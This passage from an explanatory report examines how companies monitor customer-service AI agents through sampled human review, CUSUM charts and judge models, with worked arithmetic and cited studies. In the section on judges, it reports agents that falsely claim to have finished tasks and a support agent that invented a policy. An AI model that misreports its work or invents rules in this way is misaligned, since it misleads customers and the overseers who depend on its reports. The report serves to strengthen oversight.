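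For undisputed conversations, a company can set different retention periods for different parts of the trace. The retailer might keep the full text for six months, which is more than enough for a fault discovered on day 43. It could then delete the messages and keep only the order number, the refund, and the versions of the help page and instructions until the customer can no longer bring a claim. This works better for refunds than for promises, because the retailer could no longer prove exactly what the agent told the customer. The company should record its reason for each period, since possible future usefulness is a weak purpose under the GDPR.

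A written retention policy isn't enough. The privacy professionals' association IAPP finds that most mid-sized companies have one, but often can't prove that it covers their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. The risk is greater when an outside vendor runs the agent, because Article 26 covers only logs under the deployer's control. A company that needs its vendor's traces for a dispute should secure access to them in the contract.

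## How many conversations must be checked to catch an error in time?

The retailer now keeps a full trace of all 10,000 daily conversations, but traces reveal nothing until somebody looks at them. Suppose reviewers read a random 2%, or 200 a day. The chance that they discover an error is:

chance = 1 − (1 − *p* × *q*)ⁿ

*p* is the share of conversations that contain the error, *q* is the probability that a reviewer recognises the error when reading one of them, and *n* is the number of conversations read. The chance that a reviewer catches the error in any one conversation is *p* × *q*, so the chance of missing it is 1 − *p* × *q* for one conversation and (1 − *p* × *q*)ⁿ for all *n*.

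The refund fault affects 50 conversations a day, so *p* is 0.5%. A sample of 200 will contain at least one wrong refund on about 63% of days. If reviewers recognise half of the wrong refunds they read, they will discover the fault on about 39% of days. For a 95% chance of including at least one wrong refund, they would have to read 598 conversations.

Rarer errors are much harder to find this way. If the fault affected only five conversations a day (0.05%), a daily sample would include one about 10% of the time, and reviewers would need 30 days of samples for a 95% chance of reading one. If they recognised the error in only half of the affected conversations they read, they would need 60 days for the same chance of catching it.

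### Better reading or more reading?

For rare errors, the result depends almost entirely on *n* × *p* × *q*, so doubling the share of errors that reviewers recognise helps as much as doubling the sample. Reviewers who see only transcripts, without purchase dates, might recognise one wrong refund in 20, giving them a 5% chance of discovering the fault on any day. If the trace lets them recognise one in two, the retailer gains as much as it would from reading ten times as many transcripts.

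Reviewers should also check conversations against the policy that managers approved. If they look up the return period on the badly edited help page instead, they will approve every 60-day refund, however many conversations they read.

More reading can make reviewers less careful. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which even motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than 30 minutes. A company can measure *q* by planting conversations with known errors in the reviewers' queue and counting how many they find.

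The formula doesn't include the delay before someone reads the sample. With a 39% chance of catching the fault in each day's sample, the retailer needs about two and a half days of samples on average, during which the fault costs about $10,000. If reviewers are a week behind, the average delay rises to nine and a half days and the cost to $38,000. A small sample read the same day can limit losses more than a large one read a week later.

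### How much do contact centres review?

Software vendors often claim that contact centres review 2 to 3% of conversations. Tyagi gives this range in *The Quality Intelligence Revolution* and adds that the share is often below 1%, but Tyagi works for Cisco, which sells software that scores every conversation.

Emergency services provide a better measurement. *LogiDebrief* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 911 centre in Nashville reviewed 3.32% of its calls by hand, or about 2,000 to 2,300 a month. Each review took 11.5 minutes on average, and backlogs delayed feedback. The paper also reports that the rate across the United States is often below 10%.

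Commercial contact centres probably check a similar share of conversations, judging by staffing figures. In COPC's *Contact Center Quality Assurance* (2022), a survey of more than 900 executives in late 2021, a typical outsourced centre had two quality reviewers for every 100 front-line employees. If each employee handles 50 conversations a day and a review takes as long as in Nashville, two reviewers working full time can check about 1.7% of conversations.

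These figures describe checks on human staff, and less is known about AI agents. Only 34% of the organisations in COPC's survey had a quality programme that covered self-service technology as well as staff, and the survey predates today's AI agents. In TELUS Digital's *Deployed but Not Optimized* (2026), a telephone survey of 815 decision-makers, 32% were using or piloting AI-powered tools for quality assurance and coaching, and 46% planned to invest in them. TELUS Digital, which sells services in this area, concludes that most companies lack the means to monitor AI-assisted conversations at scale. However, the published results don't include the share of conversations reviewed, and it can't be inferred from the use of these tools, because companies without them may still have people reading samples and a pilot may cover only one team.

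At Nashville's pace, the retailer would need about five full-time reviewers to read 200 conversations a day and 14 to read 598. Chats are usually quicker to review than emergency calls, but comparing a chat with its trace adds time. In ContactBabel's *The 2026 US Contact Center Decision-Makers' Guide* (2026), 73% of 207 managers and directors said that a lack of time to analyse data was already a problem.

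### What does a sample with no errors prove?

If reviewers read a random sample of 200 conversations and find no errors, the error rate could still be about 1.5%. At that rate, such a sample would contain no errors about 5% of the time. The general version is the rule of three: after *n* random checks without an error, the rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence.

| Conversations read without finding an error | Error rate could still be | Errors per day at the retailer |
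|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 150 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

A daily sample with no errors therefore doesn't rule out a fault three times as large as the refund fault. The rule is a close approximation. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates that it takes 2,995 error-free checks to conclude that an error rate is below 0.1%.

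The rule applies only if the company fixes the sample size in advance. A manager who stops reading as soon as the results look good needs a different calculation. The checks must also be independent. Reviewers can't use 200 conversations from before the help page changed at 08:50 to judge what happened afterwards, and a new version of the agent makes last week's clean sample much less informative. If reviewers recognise only half of the errors, the upper limit on the error rate doubles, so 200 clean conversations are compatible with a rate as high as 3%.

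A company that makes several claims at once needs larger samples, because each claim is another chance to be wrong. According to *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026), an auditor needs 29 clean checks to be 95% confident that one rate is below 10%. To be 95% confident that the rates in ten groups are all below 10%, the auditor needs 51 clean checks in each group.

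Even when reviewers find errors, the error rate remains uncertain. If they find five in 1,000 random conversations, the best estimate of the rate is 0.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 1.2%, or 20 to 120 errors a day at the retailer's volume. Reviewers can also disagree. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), a study of a live customer-support agent, trained assessors reviewed randomly drawn conversations without seeing the agent's version or an automated judge's scores. They reached a three-of-five consensus on the category of about 95% of the items they reviewed. At that rate, about ten of the retailer's 200 daily reviews would end without a consensus.

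### Which conversations should reviewers read first?

Reviewers can find the refund fault much faster if they concentrate on refunds. Suppose the agent normally issues 400 refunds a day and the fault adds 50 incorrect ones, so one refund in nine is wrong, compared with one conversation in 200 overall. The example assumes that reviewers recognise every error they read. The retailer could divide its 200 daily reviews as follows, placing each conversation in the first group that fits.

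| Group | Conversations a day | Read | Errors found | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 450 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Changes to identity or account details | 250 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Customer returns about the same order within 24 hours | 500 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer depends on a recently changed policy | 300 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything else, chosen at random | 8,500 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

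Even if reviewers recognise only half of the wrong refunds, the 45 refund reviews give them about a 92% chance of finding the fault each day. With 200 random conversations, the chance was 39%.

Errors in identity changes may be rare, but they deserve extra attention because a single one can give a stranger access to an account, as happened at Meta. Recently changed policies also deserve it because they are a likely source of new faults. The retailer can find the affected conversations because its traces record page versions. If a reviewer had compared the first few conversations that used version 18 of the returns page with the approved policy, the fault might have lasted only hours.

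Repeat contacts need a narrow definition if reviewers are to use them to choose which conversations to check. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, 22% of contacts with the newer agent led to another within 24 hours, and 40% within five days. A group that large contains too many harmless cases to guide reviewers. Waiting for the customer to return also adds to the delay in catching an error.

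*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) also suggests checking for tool errors, conversations that nearly reached a length limit, and successes that took suspiciously few steps, which could reveal that an agent skipped an identity check.

A sample weighted towards risk gives a misleading error rate unless somebody corrects for the weighting. The retailer's reviewers found five errors in 200 conversations, or 2.5%, although the true rate is 0.5%. The retailer corrects for this by multiplying the errors found in each group by the number of conversations each review represents. It read one refund conversation in ten, so five errors represent 50.

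The error rate in a sample weighted towards risky cases can be much higher than the overall rate. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) used a panel of language models to check 3,000 machine-translated passages, with extra passages from the riskiest groups. The panel found major errors in 6.9% of the sample, but the corrected estimate for the whole collection was 2.9%. The rate in the riskiest group was 28%, so the extra sampling did target passages where errors were more common.

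### Why keep a random sample?

Risk rules direct reviewers to the kinds of error someone has already thought of, so they would have excluded most of the silent failures Wu reviewed. The one-device policy that Cursor's AI support agent invented involved no refund or account change, so it would have fallen under "everything else" in the retailer's table.

The company also needs to review random conversations to find out how much its rules miss. Scult and colleagues describe an AI coaching tool that people in therapy used in about 350,000 conversations. An automated evaluator scored every conversation, and clinicians concentrated on those flagged for safety events, low scores or unusual length. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations. Clinicians confirmed poor quality about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones.

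That is useful for choosing what to read, but it doesn't mean that the flags found most of the problems. The paper doesn't give the share of conversations that the evaluator flagged. If it flagged 5%, and poor conversations were four times as common among those as among the rest, the flagged group would contain only about 17% of the poor conversations. The other 83% would be among the conversations that clinicians were least likely to read.

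People must read many transcripts to measure what the rules miss. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), researchers aimed to have people check 25 transcripts that a scanner had flagged and 25 that it had not, from each of several tests of AI agents. They still struggled to find 100 real violations, and their estimates of how many violations the scanner caught were very uncertain.

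The retailer's 100 random reviews have the same weakness. By the rule of three, finding no errors among them is consistent with an error rate of up to 3% in that group, or about 255 conversations a day. With only 20 random reviews, the limit would be 15%. Each company has to judge how to divide its reviews, but one that cuts the random share to almost nothing will know very little about most of its conversations.

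A computer should pick the conversations for a random sample, because a reviewer may prefer short or simple ones. Nobody can correct for that preference afterwards, since the chance of each conversation being chosen is unknown. In COPC's survey, 63% of executives reported random selection, while 25% let the reviewer choose.

### Watching totals instead of conversations

The retailer can also detect the fault by counting refunds, without reading any conversations. The difficulty is to distinguish a lasting rise from ordinary variation. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, does this by adding up small excesses from day to day:

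*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *m* − *k*)

*S*ₜ is the running score on day *t*, *x*ₜ is that day's number of refunds, and *m* is the normal number. The allowance *k* stops small excesses from adding up, and the score never falls below zero. The chart raises an alarm when the score exceeds a limit, *h*.

For the retailer, *m* is 400. The fault raises refunds to about 450, and the retailer sets *k* to 25 and *h* to 80. If every day had exactly 450 refunds, the score would develop like this:

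| Day of the fault | Refunds | Added to the score | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 450 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 450 | 25 | 75 |
| 4 | 450 | 25 | 100, alarm |

By the end of day four, the fault has cost $16,000, compared with $176,000 over the 44 days it lasted in the original example. The alarm doesn't show why refunds rose, so somebody still has to open the traces and find the help page.

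The allowance is half the rise that the retailer wants to detect. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that this choice gives the shortest average delay for a given rate of false alarms. It also makes the chart insensitive to much smaller faults. Ten extra refunds a day would be below the allowance of 25, so the score would usually stay near zero.

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) recommends this kind of monitoring for deployed language models, using a score for reliability, safety or another important property. A contact centre could chart handoffs, account changes or how often staff reverse an AI agent's decisions. Such charts detect changes, so they can miss an error that was already present when the company measured the normal level.

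### False alarms or delay?

Real refund totals vary. Suppose the retailer's daily total has a standard deviation of 30, so about two normal days in three fall between 370 and 430. If the days are independent and the variation follows a bell curve, the choice of *h* has roughly these effects:

| Alarm limit *h* | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in detecting the fault |
|---|---|---|
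| 50 | Two to three months | Under 3 days |
| 80 | About 13 months | 4 days |
| 120 | More than 10 years | 5 to 6 days |

Lowering *h* from 80 to 50 would let the retailer detect such a fault a little over a day sooner, saving about $5,000 each time, but would cause about four more false alarms a year. The change is worthwhile if checking an alarm takes an hour. A simpler alarm that sounds whenever one day's total exceeds 485 would produce about as many false alarms as *h* = 80 but take eight days on average to detect the fault.

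False alarms become a bigger problem when a company monitors many metrics. With 20 independent charts that each have a 1% chance of a false alarm per day, staff will get at least one false alarm on about 18% of days. They may then start to ignore the alarms.

Small samples can make false alarms much more common. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring in which nothing changed. The population stability index, a common measure of how much two sets of data differ, raised an alarm on all 30 days when each daily batch had 50 records. It raised an alarm on an average of 1.6 days with 200 records per batch, and on none with 300. Singh used census data, so the exact numbers may not apply to conversations, but a company should test its alarms on normal weeks before relying on them.

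A strict limit on false alarms can delay the detection of real errors. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) reports an experiment with a question-answering model in which the false-alarm rate was limited to at most 15%. The model's error risk passed the permitted level at step 280. The standard method raised the alarm around step 530, and a method that added another model's judgements to the scarce human labels raised it around step 500.

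### Busy seasons and slow drift

After Christmas, the retailer might receive 600 legitimate refund requests a day. The score would rise by 175 on the first day and trigger an alarm, although the agent had done nothing wrong. *Risk-adjusted zero-inflated Poisson CUSUM charts for monitoring influenza surveillance data* reports a simulation of seasonal data in which standard charts designed to give one false alarm every 400 days gave one every 100 to 197 days. Adjusting the expected level for the season restored the interval to about 400 days.

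Differences between weekdays can also cause false alarms. *An automated, broad-based, near real-time public health surveillance system*, a study of emergency departments in the Australian state of New South Wales, compared each day's cases with earlier counts for the same weekday. This worked better than a simpler method that had raised false alarms because of weekday patterns. But the system missed outbreaks of diarrhoea and whooping cough, which the study attributes to the risk of using too short a baseline. The retailer can reduce false alarms by charting refunds as a share of recent orders and comparing each day with earlier days of the same weekday.

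A baseline that updates itself can hide a slow rise. *Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data* describes methods that calculate the normal level from seven recent days, sometimes leaving out the latest two. If customers gradually heard about the retailer's 60-day refunds and wrong refunds grew by one a day, each day's total would be only four above the average of the previous seven days, or six above if the baseline skipped the latest two. The difference would never reach an allowance of 25.

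With the baseline fixed at 400, the chart would raise an alarm on day 38, after 741 wrong refunds worth about $59,000. The retailer could use a fixed baseline to detect slow changes and an updating one to detect sudden changes, but it would need to review the fixed one regularly as the business grows.

Totals can also stay the same when individual decisions are wrong. If the agent grants 50 refunds it should refuse and refuses 50 it should grant, the daily total remains 400. A count of refunds made more than 30 days after purchase would reveal the wrongly granted refunds on the day they began, because that count should be zero. The wrongly refused customers would not appear in any refund total, so the retailer would have to find them by reading conversations.

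## Can another AI model check every conversation?

The retailer's reviewers read 200 of its 10,000 daily conversations. A judge model, a language model that scores another model's conversations against written criteria, could read all of them. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as judges and lists prices from $0.15 to $5 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one). If the average trace has 10,000 tokens, reading every conversation would cost the retailer $15 to $500 a day, probably less than it pays the five people who read the 200. It remains unclear how many errors a judge would find and how many good conversations it would flag by mistake.

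### From conversation to flag

A judge model checks a conversation in five steps.

1. Software collects what the judge will read: the transcript or the full trace, and reference material such as the approved refund policy.
2. It adds the criteria. "Fail the conversation if the agent refunds an item bought more than 30 days earlier" is a usable criterion. "Was the agent helpful?" leaves the judge to decide what helpful means.
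3. The judge writes a short explanation and a score for each criterion, often just pass or fail.
4. Software compares the score with a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more errors but also flags more good conversations.
5. A reviewer reads the flagged conversations. If the company is testing a new version of its agent, the flags can also stop the release. Engineers call such an automatic stop a gate.

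A judge's accuracy depends heavily on how its criteria are worded. One of Nubank's judges checks whether the agent collected a full delivery address before sending a replacement card. Gupta and colleagues found that its first instructions, about 12 lines long, led it to wrongly fail conversations in which nobody needed a new card and others in which the customer had confirmed the address on file. It was right 69% of the time, compared with 78% for a judge that gave every conversation the same verdict.

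Nubank then used a program called GEPA to improve the instructions. A small model applied them to conversations that three analysts had labelled, and a stronger model used the mistakes and the analysts' explanations to propose new wording. After about 500 rounds, the instructions had grown to 80 lines. The judge now had to establish whether the customer needed a replacement, whether a physical card would be sent, and whether it would go to the address on file, before checking which address details the agent had requested. Its accuracy rose to 89%.

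### What does the judge need to read?

An AI judge can't find an error that leaves no trace in the text it receives. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested this on a simulated support desk that handles refunds, by copying correct conversations and planting one fault in each copy, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. The final reply to the customer often stayed the same.

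A judge that read only the customer's request and the final reply did not distinguish conversations with faults that left the reply unchanged from matching correct ones. Its recall, the share of real errors that a check flags, was between 34% and 76% depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the correct conversations just as often.

Mohammadi then gave the same model the full record and told it to check each step. It flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct conversations. It was much worse at checking the reply itself. When the planted fault was an invented promise to the customer, it flagged only 9 of 50. A smaller model flagged 99% of all faults but also every correct conversation, so its flags were no use for telling the two apart.

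Both models were small by current standards, and real agents' mistakes are messier than faults that a program plants one at a time. Still, the experiment suggests giving a judge the full trace and separate instructions for checking the steps and checking the reply.

False claims of success are also hard for judges to detect. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested five judge models on a customer-service benchmark, with several sets of instructions. Given one conversation in which the agent had finished the task and one in which it had only claimed to, the best combination of judge and instructions would rate the false claim as more suspicious less than 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges also tended to rate agents that admitted failure worse than agents that falsely claimed success. The models tested included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer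 ones may do better.

### Agreement with people is not recall

Companies usually test a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of human raters. The share of matching verdicts can be high even if the judge finds no errors. At the retailer, 99.5% of conversations are free of the refund fault, so a judge that passes everything would agree with a perfect reviewer 99.5% of the time but have a recall of zero.

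Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, which corrects raw agreement for chance, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The correction can be large. On one set of expert-rated answers, Norman and colleagues found that judges with about 85% raw agreement had a kappa of only about 0.48. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared judges with each other and in some cases found high raw agreement with a kappa-like score near zero. This can happen when one verdict is much more common than the other, as it is in customer service.

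In *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the British bank NatWest reports on an agent that asks customers about suspected fraud, scams and disputed payments, then directs them to the right team. Bank experts and a judge based on GPT-4.1 each gave yes-or-no ratings. Their raw agreement was 79% to 92% on criteria such as factual accuracy and compliance with policy, but only about 60% on empathy and customer frustration.

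If the experts and the judge each passed 80% of conversations on every criterion, they would agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Agreement of 79% would then give a kappa of 0.34, agreement of 92% would give 0.75, and agreement of 60% would be worse than chance. Atreya and colleagues conclude that people may still need to check emotionally difficult cases. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) studied phone agents in telecoms and retail, and they also recommend keeping people involved where a rating depends on context.

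NatWest's agreement figures don't show the judge's recall. The bank did measure recall for a separate component that detects when a customer needs a handoff, and both recall and precision (the share of flags that are correct) exceeded 90%. It could measure recall because it had prepared phrases that it knew should trigger a handoff.

Accuracy figures don't determine recall either. Nubank set aside 27 of its 90 labelled conversations for the final test of its address judge. An accuracy of 89% means the judge got 24 right and three wrong. Six of the 27 belonged to the rarer class. If those six were the agent's failures, the judge's recall could be anywhere from 50%, if all three mistakes were missed failures, to 100%, if all three were false alarms.

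### The judge whose warnings reached nobody

To measure recall, someone has to find the errors independently of the judge. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) did this in *Catching One in Five* for a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders, using a Singapore coffee brand as the test case. The agent searches the menu, changes the customer's cart and answers questions in English and Mandarin. It must get explicit confirmation before placing an order.

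A program generated the test conversations from 34 kinds of situation, such as large group orders and complicated diets. Most conversations had five to nine customer messages. A judge model gave each conversation a pass or fail on three criteria: whether the agent understood the customer's intent, matched the brand's voice, and personalised the service. The judge could also note suspected bugs. A separate release gate decided whether each conversation passed overall. People then read the full conversations and tool calls.

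In one batch, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the gate had caught two of them (22%). In a batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects, and the gate had caught none. Both samples are small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 55% for the first catch rate and from 0% to 14% for the second.

The two results are not quite consistent. The study's numbering places the first batch within the 100 conversations, all of which the gate passed. The two problems reportedly caught in that batch were probably in the judge's separate log of low scores. The gate's own recall may therefore have been zero in both batches.

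In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs. Of these, 114 concerned the confirmation step or the contents of the cart, and the judge filed 113 of those under "brand voice". None of the 125 notes caused the gate to fail a conversation.

**Missing categories.** Placing an order without permission is a broken safeguard rather than a mistake of tone, but the judge had no category for broken safeguards or for losing track of the cart. Brand voice was the loosest of its three categories. Of the 30 recurring problems that people found across all batches, 15 were of types the judge had no category for, including all that involved safety or recovery from a misunderstanding.

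**The gate did not use the judge's scores or notes.** It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke one of a few fixed rules. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, it recorded 121 failures, and in every one the agent had not responded. It passed all 144 conversations in which the agent responded and the judge wrote a note.

Zhang and colleagues suggest adding the missing categories and letting them trigger the gate. Somebody would then see the warnings, but the study doesn't report how many of the 125 notes were right. In a separate check, two people read 80 of the generated conversations without seeing the judge's scores. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, for a total of 16 different conversations, or 20%. The judge had written notes on 57% of the 220. If the two sets were similar, most of the notes were false alarms, and a gate that acted on every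 note would have blocked more than half of all conversations.

The human readers also missed real defects, which accounted for seven of their eight disagreements. The count of 23 defects in the batch of 100 comes mainly from one analyst's reading, so the true number may be higher.

### Why errors that span several turns are missed

A judge can see some errors in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in Vietnamese to an English question. Zhang and colleagues report that their judge was moderately good at catching these errors and worst at catching those it could find only by comparing different parts of the conversation.

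In one test, a customer asks for the total price of a flat white, then how much caffeine it contains, then whether it is stronger than a latte, and then asks the agent to "just confirm my order". The order is the flat white from three messages earlier. The agent's last reply may be polite and fluent even if the agent has lost the order or changed its price. In another test, the customer remembers a dairy allergy after filling the cart but asks the agent to confirm anyway. A reviewer can't judge the reply without knowing what is in the cart.

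Zhang and colleagues propose giving the judge a summary of the cart, the order awaiting confirmation, any allergies and any request for a human, as they stood before and after each turn. They haven't tested this. They expect that new categories alone would label errors better but wouldn't find many more errors that span several turns. Yet the judge wrote 114 notes about these subjects, so it was evidently detecting something about them, even if some of the notes were wrong.

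The percentages would differ on live traffic, because the test program deliberately generated many of the situations in which this judge was weakest, and the study covers one agent, one brand and one judge. But missing categories and a disconnected gate are design faults that could occur in any system. An operator can check for them by planting a known error and seeing whether a warning reaches a person.

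### Can a company correct for a judge's mistakes?

If a company knows how often its judge is wrong, it can estimate the true error rate from the flagged rate. Besides recall, it needs the judge's specificity, the share of error-free conversations that the judge passes. Flags come from two sources, real errors that the judge catches and good conversations that it flags by mistake:

flagged rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

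Solving this for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They estimate the share of correct answers rather than errors, so recall and specificity swap places in their version.

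Suppose a judge flags 1% of conversations, has a recall of 22% and never flags a good conversation. The estimated true rate of faulty conversations is then 0.01 / 0.22, or about 4.5%. The table shows how much this estimate depends on the assumptions. Its lowest and highest recall values are the ends of the confidence interval from the ordering agent's first batch. The figures are only illustrative, because that study measured the share of recurring problems caught, while the formula requires the share of faulty conversations caught.

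| Flagged rate | Recall | Specificity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 100% | 4.5% |
| 1% | 6.3% | 100% | 16% |
| 1% | 54.7% | 100% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 22% | 99.5% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 22% | 99% | 0% |

In the last row, false alarms alone would account for every flag. A drop of one percentage point in specificity reduces the estimate from 4.5% to zero.

The correction fails if the judge flags nothing. With a recall of 22% and perfect specificity, the formula gives 0 / 0.22, or zero errors. It would have given the same result for the ordering agent's 100 conversations, which contained 23 defects, so the 22% clearly didn't apply there. A gate that never flags anything has a recall of 0% and a specificity of 100%, and the formula becomes 0 / 0, which is undefined. Its flag count is zero whether no conversations are faulty or half of them are. Zero flags are reassuring only if somebody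 has recently shown that the judge catches known errors of the same kind.

The correction is also unreliable for weak judges. The formula divides by recall + specificity − 1, which is close to zero for a judge that barely beats guessing, so every uncertainty is magnified. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports values of about 0.40 in mathematics and 0.09 in biology for a judge that marked another model's exam answers. At 0.09, an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate changes the estimate by about 11 points.

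To measure a judge's recall and specificity, people have to label a set of conversations with and without errors. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labels are enough to estimate the true rate to within a range of ten percentage points. That range is far too wide for a fault that affects 0.5% of conversations. By the rule of three, the retailer would need about 3,000 good conversations with no false alarms to show that specificity is above 99.9%.

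A company can avoid much of this work by applying the correction only where errors are common. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) did this when searching police crash reports for cases involving pregnancy. Only about one report in a thousand was a real case, so even a specificity slightly below 100% would have produced more false cases than real ones. The study therefore corrected the count only within reports that an earlier search had picked out. The retailer could do the same with refunds, one in nine of which is wrong.

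### When most flags are false

Even a very good judge produces mostly false flags if errors are rare. Suppose the retailer's judge has a recall of 90% and flags 2% of good conversations. In a day's 10,000 conversations, it flags 45 of the 50 wrong refunds and 199 of the 9,950 good conversations. Only 45 of the 244 flagged conversations contain real errors, so the judge's precision is 18%.

| Share of good conversations flagged | Real errors flagged | False flags | Precision |
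|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45 | 199 | 18% |
| 0.5% | 45 | 50 | 47% |
| 0.1% | 45 | 10 | 82% |

With a precision of 18%, reviewers who read the 244 flagged conversations find 45 wrong refunds, compared with about one if they read 200 random conversations. Reading the flagged conversations at Nashville's pace would take about six reviewers, one more than the retailer has. The greater danger is that reviewers who find nothing wrong in four out of five flagged conversations will stop reading them carefully.

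The retailer can raise precision by having the judge check only refunds. Among 450 refunds, it would flag 45 of the 50 wrong ones and 8 of the 400 correct ones, a precision of 85%. A fixed rule that compares the purchase date with the refund date would do even better for this fault. Asking the judge several times is less useful. Mohammadi tried taking the majority verdict of three runs, which cost more and brought no measurable improvement.

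Precision can be much higher on a test set than on live traffic, because test sets usually contain a far larger share of errors. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, the judge that checks a referral programme's support agent had a precision of 83% and a recall of 74% on 1,025 answers. These figures imply that human assessors had marked errors in about 69% of the answers.

The researchers examined all 291 disagreements between the judge and the assessors. In 40 cases, the judge correctly flagged missing information that the assessors had overlooked. In 70, a display fault had garbled currency symbols, so the assessors marked errors that weren't in the original answers. In 103, the judge missed a real error. Correcting the labels for the display fault and the missing information raises recall to about 83%. But the judge still flagged about 19% of the acceptable answers, mostly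 for unsupported additions that the assessors considered harmless. At the retailer's error rate, it would flag about 42 wrong refunds and 1,900 good conversations a day, a precision of 2%.

### Different judges report different error rates

In the same study, four judge models followed the same instructions to check the same answers from two versions of the agent. The table shows the share of text answers that each judge flagged as hallucinations, which here include unsupported statements, contradictions and broken response rules.

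| Judge | Earlier version | Final version | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.6% | 8.6% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.5% | 9.5% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.5% | 1.5% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.2% | 1.7% | 67% |

All four rated the final version as better. But its hallucination rate was 1.5% or 9.5% depending on the judge, so a published rate means little without the judge's name and measured recall. Switching judges could cut a company's reported error rate by four fifths without any change to the agent.

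Keeping the same judge doesn't entirely solve the problem, because it may make different mistakes with a new version of the agent. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with test results for 35 coding agents and two customer-service agents. One judge preferred the customer-service agent that was nine percentage points worse, because it penalised the better one for a habit that didn't affect the result.

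Li also tried correcting the judges with error rates measured on the previous version of an agent. For the coding agents, this increased the average error in comparing two versions from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. It is safer for people to label new conversations after each release, using the same tasks for the old and new versions.

Details that should make no difference can also affect a verdict. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) gives an example in which a judge reversed its verdict on a conversation after the researchers changed only the human employee's name. A company can test for this by changing names in a sample of conversations and running the judge again. The judge's software also needs checking. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports that an AI checker built for Wu's assistant had ten silent failures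 during development.

### Do Nubank's results show that judges work?

Nubank has the strongest published evidence for judge models in customer service. Gupta and colleagues used them to develop five agents and set a minimum level of human agreement before relying on automated scores. For the card-delivery agent, they tested ten versions on real customers, starting each with 1% of traffic and using the judges' scores to drop unpromising ones. Versions that the judges failed less often generally received better ratings from customers. The two best had failure rates 20 to 25 percentage points below the original system's.

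Customer satisfaction, measured by the transactional net promoter score, improved for all five agents in A/B tests, which assign customers at random to the old or new system. The figures below are changes in percentage points.

| Agent | Satisfaction | Satisfaction compared with human experts | Self-service rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | +37 | −10 | +29 |
| Debt management | +40 | −23.6 | +2.9 |
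| Credit limits | +4.5 | −7.1 | +7.5 |
| Card management | +38.3 | −1.1 | +4.8 |
| Product explanations | +12.3 | −6.2 | −1.5 |

Random assignment makes it likely that the new agents caused these gains. The judges' contribution is less clear, because the agents also gained new abilities. The original card-delivery system could only search help pages and transfer customers to staff, while later versions could track a card and send a new one. Customers would probably have liked these additions however Nubank had tested them.

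The results do suggest that judges can help a company choose between versions of an agent, which is easier than finding individual errors. A judge that misses half of all failures can still rank two agents correctly if it misses the same share for both, but it will understate the difference between them. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) shows that the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by the gap between the judge's recall and its false-alarm rate. If an update cuts errors from 5% to 3%, a judge with a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10% will report an improvement of one percentage point instead of two.

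Nubank also used kappa, but to compare judge models with each other. For a criterion about failures to replace a card, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini had a kappa of 0 with the first instructions and 0.745 with the improved ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 reached 0.95. Clearer instructions evidently made the models interpret the criterion the same way. But GPT-4.1-mini was right about only 82% of the test conversations on this criterion, and models that agree so closely probably share many mistakes. Across the four criteria for which the study reports accuracy, the improved judges were right 73% to 89% of the time.

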